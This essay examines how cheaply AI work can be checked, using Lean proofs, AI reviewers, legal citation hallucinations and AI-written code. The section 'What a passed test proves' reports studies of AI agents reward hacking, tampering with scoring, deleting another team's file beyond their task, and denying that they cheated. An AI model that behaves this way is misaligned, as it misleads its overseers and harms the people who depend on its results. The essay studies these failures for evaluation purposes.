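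Catalini and colleagues object that AI checkers may create false confidence. In their model, AI checking caps the cost of verifying a task, and the cap falls as computing power grows, so more work counts as verified. But if the checker has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, the errors remain, and people may stop looking for them. Catalini and colleagues assume this overlap rather than measure it, and they make an exception for fields such as mathematics, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it.

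### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in complete detail. A program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Because the kernel applies fixed rules, there is no reason to expect it to miss the same errors as an AI that wrote the proof.

Until recently, translating a research paper into Lean took experts a long time. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do it by following a set of instructions. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, introducing Taylor's post, doubted he would have believed this in 2024.

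On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computing time per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly convert that to between $100 and $1,000 in *On mass-produced math*. Human referees could not read hundreds of research papers nearly that fast.

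About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without Lean code the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

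The withdrawals alone are weak evidence for Lean, because a single error occurring at random would have had a 55 percent chance of being in a paper without Lean code. The better reason to trust the checked papers is that the kernel would normally reject a formal proof with a wrong sign.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. Xena gives an incorrect Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that was true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept its proof.

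Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. Some of that code proved only intermediate results, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. But a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the main theorem.

An expert can usually compare the formal statement with the original quickly, but sometimes the definitions are very long. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. As of November, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the definitions for one part of the list, though the proof's success was strong evidence that they were right. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection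 of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, also warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

Machine checking has smaller drawbacks too. Checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. Even so, reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. Most professional work has no equivalent of the kernel, because nobody can write formal rules for what makes a legal brief or a diagnosis correct.

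### An AI reviewer that trusted the draft

A machine can compare the figures in the analysts' brief with a company's filings, which makes them easier to check than a judgment, though harder than a proof. Lijo's AI reviewer, a Claude model, could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. The reviewer corrected 32 percent of planted errors when Lijo limited it to one lookup, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine.

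In the main test, the reviewer chose how much to check. Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of which had a wrong figure, and varied the instructions' description of the drafter's error rate.

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Average lookups per brief | Briefs with an error after review |
|---|---|---|
| The true error rate, 30% | 9 | 0% |
| An error rate of 3% | 1.9 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with a warning to treat that figure as unverified | 2.1 | 17.5% |

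With the false 3 percent figure, the AI reviewer looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 drafts. It corrected an error whenever it looked at a line that exposed it, but it missed nine of the 12 errors because it hadn't looked at such a line. The warning barely helped, since in 26 reviews it noted that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

Under the time values set in the instructions, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Those values explain much of the behavior, because at three minutes per lookup, a full check wastes time when only 3 percent of drafts are wrong. For a machine, a lookup actually costs very little. If an escaped error does $600 of damage and a full AI review costs as much as ten cents, the review pays for itself if at least one draft in 6,000 is wrong.

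A firm could therefore require all nine lookups every time and leave claims about the drafter's accuracy out of the instructions. The lookup requirement would be hard to enforce with tired employees but easy with software that counts lookups. The experiment tested only one model, on planted errors, with a tool that always showed the right line of the right filing. An AI that had to find the filing itself, or judge whether a profit forecast was reasonable, would have more ways to go wrong.

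### When the checker makes the same mistake

Many British business leaders already use one AI model to fact-check another, according to a survey reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). In that survey, 56 percent said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. The survey doesn't show whether a second model had checked those insights, or how many other errors such checks caught.

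A second model helps less the more often it repeats the first one's mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

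Those models are probably better used to decide which questions a person should check than to vote on the answers. If all 15 give the same answer, it is very likely right. If they disagree, a person can check the question, much as a lender investigates when a borrower defaults. With so many models, though, someone might have to check a large share of the questions.

Buying the second model from another company may not make it independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when AI "judges" choose the better of two answers, errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. More accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Some of these shared errors may come from the human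 ratings used as the standard, since people disagree about quality and don't always state their grading rules.

The overlap varies enormously between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures it as

cases where both models give the same wrong answer ÷ cases where at least one is wrong

On a set of difficult science questions, the similarity scores of four example pairs of models ranged from 0.465 to 0.021. If the two models in each pair were equally accurate, the second would repeat up to 63 percent of the first one's errors in the most similar pair and about 4 percent in the least similar.

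Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 briefs, 50 of them wrong, and a second AI redoes each one and flags every difference. At those rates, up to 32 faulty briefs would get past the checker most similar to the drafting AI, and only two would get past the least similar. In Lijo's model, a person who spends nine minutes on each brief lets through 8.5. Replacing that person with the most similar checker would therefore make the work much worse, while the least similar checker would improve it. Where nobody checks the briefs now, even the most similar checker would help.

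The danger that Catalini and colleagues describe is real, but it depends on which checker a firm uses and what the AI replaces. A firm can measure the overlap in two models' errors by having people audit a sample of the briefs on which both models agree. Asking a model to check its own work is the least promising option, and Ahuja's test found no detectable gain in accuracy.

### What a passed test proves

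Tests avoid shared blind spots if they check the work against something outside the model, such as the total a program should return. But an AI agent may find a way to pass a test without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for AI agents in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company gives each model 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a file that another team was using.

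Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but the rates don't directly measure the share of passed tests that are false, since deleting another team's file, for example, is a different failure from faking a result.

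A pass is also weaker evidence on harder tasks, where the user most needs the test. Suppose an agent cheats successfully on half the tasks it can't do. If it can do 80 of 100 tasks, it passes 90, and 11 percent of the passes are false. If it can do only 20, it passes 60, and two-thirds are false. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that 37 percent of passes on a set of computer security tasks involved cheating.

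Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a good substitute for checking its work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent did. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent cheated. A company that uses many agents would therefore do well to remove rejected work from the agents' shared records and keep some tests hidden.

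### What gets cheaper to check

Checking AI work costs much less when a machine can compare it with fixed rules or a trustworthy record. In most jobs, that comparison covers only some of what the user needs to know.

| Work | What a machine can check cheaply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether each step follows | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Software | Whether it passes a given test | Whether the test covers what users need |
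| Financial brief | Whether the figures match the filings | Whether the brief left out something important |
| Legal memo | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is sound |
| Tax return | Whether the sums and rules are right | Whether the client reported all their income |
| Business strategy | Whether the starting figures are right | Whether the plan will work |

AI can also help with the right-hand column, for example by reading a cited case and giving an opinion on whether it supports the argument. But the user then depends on a model's judgment, and the main concern becomes correlated errors. More computing power cannot supply a missing record, such as what a patient said in an unrecorded appointment, and checks on long-term advice still have to wait for the outcome.

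A client who receives a checklist from the author has to trust that the author filled it in honestly. With the brief and the public filings, the client could run the same check for a few cents. If running it helps clients catch more of the errors that analysts miss, analysts who fear losing clients will have more reason to check their work, even if most clients never run the check. This applies to errors such as wrong revenue figures, but it does little to help a client judge whether the analyst's forecast is any good.

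## Law: the evidence of court records

Anyone can check for free whether a case cited in an American court filing exists. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, has an online tool that finds a case from its citation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the project's software for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. Opposing lawyers have good reason to check, because an invented case discredits the other side's argument.

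The people responsible are also easy to identify. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing vouch that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In one case involving legal authorities invented by AI, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed broke the rule.

Errors in court filings can therefore come to light within days. The Delaware lawyer who later removed the quotation marks but not the errors filed his brief on January 22, 2026, and his opponents exposed it on January 27, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. Sullivan & Cromwell filed its faulty motion on April 9, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. By April 18, the firm had heard from Boies Schiller and apologized.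 KPMG's faulty report, by contrast, stayed in circulation for eight months.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court cases involving AI-invented material in April 2025. By late November 2026 he had found 2,334 worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It omits false citations that no judge wrote about.

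Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October. Of the 1,492 cases, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 through October.

That growth depends on three things: how much lawyers use AI, how often the AI is wrong, and how hard people look for errors. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) provides a rough measure of AI use. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal civil complaints and found AI-written text in 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Over roughly the same period, the yearly number of lawyers' cases in the database rose 90-fold. More AI use would explain an 18-fold rise, and AI models were improving, so much of the rest probably came from people looking harder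 for errors. Judges and opposing lawyers had learned what to look for, and Charlotin had started counting the cases.

The comparison is crude because it starts from only four cases and complaints cite less case law than briefs do. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors can wrongly flag people who aren't native English speakers and can miss paraphrased AI text. False alarms seem a minor problem here, since the detector raised only one in 800 tests on text from before the AI period, but missed AI text could be a bigger problem.

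The count began to fall in 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. In April he had said the rate was still increasing, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Charlotin now attributes the decline largely to better AI models, Robert reports.

Part of the decline may disappear as more cases are found. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 when 2025 ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so Charlotin must have found about 230 of the older cases later. Still, the database has grown by about 3.4 cases a day since October 10, down from five a day between mid-May and that date, which suggests that some of the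 decline is real. That could be partly because lawyers have become more careful, or because judges no longer bother to write about a familiar problem.

Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. His coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easiest to get. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). We can't tell from the difference between the two countries' case counts whose lawyers check more.

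### Who gets caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the law firms in 114 American cases from the database, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and another 40 percent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

Pfefferkorn suggests, plausibly, that overworked lawyers in small offices are especially tempted by AI, but also notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession. Without a count of AI-assisted filings by firm size, we can't tell from the 90 percent figure whether small firms make more errors per filing. Large firms have more people to check citations, though Sullivan & Cromwell's extensive policies and training didn't prevent its errors.

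Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56 percent of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31 percent. One possible reason is that defense lawyers often bill their clients by the hour for checking, while many plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the winnings and bear the cost of the extra time themselves.

### Whether fear of punishment is enough

Penalties range from a warning to more than $100,000. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2026) declined to punish a lawyer who understood how serious his mistake was. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after standing by cases that ChatGPT had invented. The largest amount the database lists for a lawyer in the United States is $110,204, from an Oregon case. Vaquill reports that the court found that deleting the fake cases while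 leaving the claims about the law in place was a cover-up.

Those figures are exceptional. Vaquill found a dollar amount for only 158 of the 587 lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116. The amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines, and the records are incomplete.

Whether such penalties justify a check depends on the kind of error. An invented case can be caught by looking it up, which takes about a minute. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because someone has to read it. The table assumes that a brief has 20 citations, that the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, and that a check catches every error. The chances in it are guesses.

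| | Does the case exist? | Does it support the point? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check 20 citations | 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| Cost of the check | $100 | $1,500 |
| Chance that the draft has such an error | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that someone catches it after filing | 80% | 30% |
| Loss from getting caught that would justify the check | $2,500 | $50,000 |

The last row is the cost of the check divided by the product of the two chances. A $3,000 penalty would just justify looking up the cases if every lawyer who got caught had to pay it. But the database suggests that a lawyer who gets caught has only a 27 percent chance of paying $3,000, so the expected penalty is about $800, which isn't enough. For many lawyers, embarrassment and lost clients probably make up the difference.

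Software changes the first column more than penalties do. If an automated lookup cuts the cost of a check to $5, checking is worth the money for anyone who would lose more than $125 if caught. If the AI improves so that only one draft in 200 has an invented case, that threshold rises to $1,250, compared with $25,000 for checking by hand.

Spending five hours reading every case is hard to justify by fear of punishment alone. Lawyers also have reason to read the cases because misunderstanding one can lose them the argument. That reason is strongest in large disputes and weak in a routine motion they expect to win anyway.

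### Errors an opponent won't mention

AI tools made for lawyers also get the law wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in tools that search a legal database before answering. The study counted an answer as wrong if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. At 17 percent, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have an 84 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The researchers tested the tools in 2024 and included deliberately tricky questions, so the figures are a poor guide to routine research with current tools.

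Newer models make subtler mistakes. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to concede, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Commercial services that track overturned decisions can catch the third kind of mistake, but catching the first two requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

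Opposing lawyers gain by exposing an invented case, but they gain by keeping quiet when the other side's AI has conceded a point or dropped its best argument. The counterparty check therefore works mainly for errors that favor the side that made them. It may also weaken when both sides rely on AI. In June 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir 2026) reported that a judge had removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both were using AI to argue it.

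Judges can miss errors too, particularly when lawyers write their orders for them. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court adopted a proposed order that contained invented citations (Ars Technica, *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). A state appeals court threw out the order in 2025, but only because the wife had appealed.

### Court rules and the bill for checking

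R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that courts or bar associations in 38 American states have issued rules or guidance on lawyers' use of AI. The rules and guidance differ widely. The federal court for northern Texas requires a statement on the first page of any filing written with AI, while New York's state courts discourage disclosure requirements. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring certificates about AI use but decided against it.

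Disclosure may help opponents decide what to check, but it doesn't require the author to check anything first. A 2026 change to Florida's court rules requires filings to include a statement that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by the UNC Law Library. But a lawyer can sign that statement without opening a single case, and the same is true of the certification Rule 11 already requires in federal court.

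A rule that requires some evidence of checking might do more. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Shay Elbaum that people who cite unpublished cases should attach copies. A lawyer looking for a copy of an invented case would usually discover that it didn't exist, and the judge wouldn't have to search for it. The rule wouldn't stop everyone, since the lawyers in *Mata* responded to doubts about their cases by submitting copies that ChatGPT had also invented. Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office, which would give a better count of the errors judges punish, but not of those nobody finds.

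When opponents do the checking, judges sometimes make the side that made the error reimburse them. An Alabama lawyer had to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it spent on AI fabrications, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In a New York case, both the lawyers and their clients had to compensate the opponent, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

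Recovering the money is harder when the person who wrote the filing has no lawyer. The law firm Arnold & Porter won more than $66,000 against one such person, but Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted only about 24 whom US judges had fined since mid-2023. New York's state judges have generally avoided large fines for non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers’ AI Mistakes* (2026). Many non-lawyers couldn't pay a large fine, and may have used AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

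The public pays for the judge's time. Shah and Levy found that the share of federal civil cases involving people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, rose from a long-term average of about 11 percent to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. By mid-2025, these cases generated more than two and a half times as many docket entries in their first 180 days as before capable AI models appeared. Not all of that activity is checking, and the study can't prove that AI caused it. But Congress would have to create any new federal judgeships, so when judges spend more time on these filings, they have less for other cases.

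### Legal work that no opponent reads

Most legal work never reaches a judge, and no equivalent of Charlotin's database covers it. The other party's lawyer also reads a contract, but if an AI draft leaves out the limit on what a seller would owe after a failure, the buyer's lawyer may gain by saying nothing. Under American ethics guidance from 1986, lawyers should point out an agreed clause that the other side has dropped by accident, but they don't have to correct a bad bargain. The mistake may then stay hidden until the parties have a dispute, which many never do.

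In 2025 LegalBenchmarks.ai, a research project, compared AI tools with lawyers on 30 contract-drafting tasks. The best tool produced a reliable draft for 22 of them, and the lawyers for 17. That difference could be due to chance, but both produced many unreliable drafts for a reviewer to catch.

The client is usually the only person outside the firm who reads an advice letter, a standard example of a credence good. Lawyers decide how thoroughly to check AI-written advice. According to Vaquill, the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance sets no minimum, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

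People who use a chatbot as their lawyer, by contrast, bear most of the loss if it is wrong. They have a strong reason to check its work, but often can't do so without paying for the lawyer they were trying to do without. They can look up for free whether a case exists, but not whether a claim is worth bringing. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that judges were more likely to dismiss complaints flagged as AI-written, and that the people who filed them won no more often. These people may have had weaker cases, so the findings don't show that using AI hurt them.

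The companies that sell such help have not always checked it either. The US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 under an order that became final in 2025. More recently, Bloomberg Law reports, an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. The insurer was the other party to that settlement and had to deal with the consequences.

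Court claims can also go unread when the defendant doesn't respond. Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* reports that many defendants in eviction, debt and foreclosure cases never appear and lose by default. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that more than 70 percent of debt lawsuits ended in default where data was available. If AI puts the wrong amount in such a claim, the defendant, who has the most reason to notice the error, isn't there.

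Unchecked documents were a problem in American foreclosures long before AI could write them. An employee of the lender GMAC signed up to 10,000 documents a month, including sworn statements whose contents he hadn't checked. Thousands of uncontested cases went through without anyone questioning the documents. The practice became a national scandal in 2010, after a volunteer lawyer in Maine questioned the employee under oath for a homeowner who was contesting her foreclosure.

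AI-run law firms have started with similar work. In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorized Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 and charges as little as £2 for a letter. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work, and the regulator said the system would not be able to suggest case law. One founder planned to check every document at first and only a sample later. Clients must approve each step, but they have little reason to object if a letter asks for too much.

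## Software: the evidence of code repositories

A program with a misspelled command often won't run, whereas an AI-written debt letter can ask for the wrong amount without anyone noticing. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a computer, reject many mistakes within seconds. Tests run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one, and programmers can repeat them at almost no cost. If a fault gets past both and crashes the program, users complain. This feedback may help explain why programmers took up AI so early. Murray notes that AI use has so far clustered in work that people can check quickly.

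These checks cover only part of what can go wrong. Suppose a small online shop asks an AI agent for a page where customers can see their past orders. A test would catch a wrong total. But if customers can open each other's orders by changing a number in the web address, the page still works for honest customers and passes the shop's tests. A thief is the person most likely to find the flaw, and gains by not reporting it. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read data from the memory of web servers, was in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL for two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014.

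Tests also can't show that the shop asked for the wrong thing. If the owner misunderstands how tax applies to discounted goods, and the AI writes both the code and the tests from the owner's instructions, the tests all pass. Tests miss poor design too. If the AI copies the tax formula into six files, the page works until the rate changes and someone updates only five of them.

Finally, code that nobody on the team understands can still pass its tests. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) studied diaries that 207 Swedish students kept during an eight-week project. Some had accepted AI code they couldn't explain, and got stuck when they later had to change it. Ahmad argues that telling students to verify AI output isn't enough, because those who rely most on it often lack the knowledge to do so. Professionals know more, but they may face the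 same problem in an unfamiliar programming language.

### Defects that stayed in the code

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which records every saved change, or commit. Some AI tools sign their commits as author or co-author. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues used these signatures to find 302,579 AI-written commits in 6,299 public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The commits came from five tools, including Claude and GitHub Copilot.

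The researchers used static analysis, which searches code for known kinds of faults without running it, to check the files before and after each commit. They counted a problem only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

| Kind of problem | Number added | Commits that added at least one | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell (makes code harder to maintain) | 432,748 | 8.5% | An instruction that hides every error |
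| Correctness | 28,931 | 0.5% | A variable that nobody defined |
| Security | 22,687 | 1.7% | A file path that an attacker could manipulate |

About 9 percent of the commits added a problem. Correctness problems were rare, but there were about 18 in each affected commit. The AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

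Liu and colleagues then looked for each problem in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 they could trace, 22.7 percent were still there. The share was 21.3 percent for problems less than three months old and 22.8 percent for those older than nine months. If programmers kept finding and fixing problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. They seem instead to fix a problem soon or not at all, although the older and newer commits may differ in other ways.

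Repair times varied. In the document tool Stirling-PDF, a maintainer removed an unused variable the next day. In Firecrawl, which collects text from websites, an undefined variable that crashed one function stayed in the code for 42 days. A crash like this gets noticed only when someone runs that part of the program.

The 22.7 percent figure is the share of flagged problems that survived, not the share of AI code that is faulty, and most of the flagged problems were code smells. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged problems by hand and found that about 14 percent weren't real. They also did not compare the AI code with code written by humans, who leave plenty of unused variables too.

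Still, free software can find nearly all of these problems in seconds, so the cost of detection can't explain why more than 100,000 remained. Someone also has to read the warnings, dismiss the false ones and make the repairs. In Lijo's model, finding an error is worthwhile only if leaving it in costs more than repairing it. An unused variable may never waste even the two minutes it takes to remove. A security hole can do far more harm, but often to the program's users rather than its programmers.

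### How many changes does a person read?

On GitHub, programmers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which someone who controls the project can review and then merge into the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and compared agents with people in repositories that had pull requests from both.

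| Recorded reviews | By agents, all repositories | By agents, shared repositories | By people, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| From AI reviewers only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| From at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared repositories, people reviewed agents' work about as often as they reviewed other people's. The low review rate for AI-written changes in the first column therefore seems to be due mostly to the kind of project, not to who wrote the change. A developer working alone can also read an agent's change and merge it without leaving a comment, so a missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

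A recorded human review may also involve very little checking. In the shared repositories, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2 percent of those on people's changes. Duma and colleagues classed comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

Human review of agents' work seems to have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the merged changes written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the 14 percent that is normal for human-written changes. But in 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who reviewed an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written changes.

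Agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depending on whether researchers count the developer who instructed the agent as an independent reviewer. That developer can catch a bug but is unlikely to notice a mistake in their own instructions. In the shop example, the owner would read the tax calculation and find that it matched their request.

Changes that a person and an AI wrote together may get the least outside attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone else. When the contributor had no earlier ownership of the code, the share was 87 percent, and merging took about four hours on average. The paper suggests that many of these changes were easy fixes, which could justify a quick look. By contrast, only 1.3 percent of pull requests written by AI alone were closed without any comment or review.

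The evidence on waiting times is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' changes several times faster than people's, while Chen and Stratton found that reviews inside firms slowed after the firms adopted agents. These findings can both be true, because a developer who starts an agent on a personal project can merge its work immediately, while a change in a firm may have to wait for a colleague to review it. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-written code.

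AI reviewers haven't clearly shortened the wait for code review. Earlier research that Duma and colleagues summarize found that these tools can save some manual work but can also add comments without speeding up reviews. Programmers acted on AI comments more often when the comments included specific code to use.

What happens after a merge is harder to trace. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 807 repositories that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Development sped up only temporarily, but the code became more complex and stayed that way. Google's DORA research program found in its 2024 and 2025 surveys that more AI use was associated with less stable software releases, meaning that more of them failed or needed urgent repairs. Neither result shows that skipped reviews were the cause.

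### What a failure costs the programmer

Suppose a review takes half an hour and costs $60. A firm that would lose $500,000 in an outage should review every change if doing so prevents at least one outage in about 8,300 changes. For a hobbyist who would lose $200, a review is worth the cost only if it prevents a failure in at least 30 percent of changes.

Large firms can lose far more than $500,000 from a software failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's automated checks had approved the update because one of them had a bug. AI-written code had no known part in the failure, but losses on that scale give firms a reason to pay for several kinds of checks, including human review and releasing updates to a few machines first.

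Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that people remain involved as AI automates parts of the company's AI research. The 88 percent figure doesn't measure how many changes people review. Someone who tells an agent what to build has steered the change even if they never read the result, and another engineer may still read the other 12 percent of changes before they go into use.

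Vendors of critical software, such as operating systems and browsers, also have to worry about attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which limited Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at hacking, to selected organizations that could use it to secure their software. In October, Google similarly gave trusted cyber defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon, without the model's usual restrictions on hacking (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

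These vendors have a strong reason to look for security flaws now, because attackers will probably get comparable tools. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos was a clear advance at exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. Better exploitation can still reduce the work of checking, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real. But these searches cover whole products, including code that people wrote decades ago, so they don't show how closely vendors read each new AI-written change.

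Small firms and hobbyists often have no colleague to review their code and little to lose. In 2025, an employee of the coding platform Replit examined 1,645 apps built with Lovable, a rival service that turns written requests into working apps. In 170 of them, strangers could access information about the app's users, who had no say in whether the app was checked. Replit had a commercial interest in the result, but anyone could have confirmed it by opening the same apps.

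Few of these builders would pay a security expert, and many wouldn't understand the expert's report. The platform is better placed to pay, since one automatic scan can cover every app it hosts. But a scan can't always distinguish information published on purpose from information exposed by mistake, and a platform that advertises speed may not want to interrupt its customers with warnings.

### Maintainers and unwanted contributions

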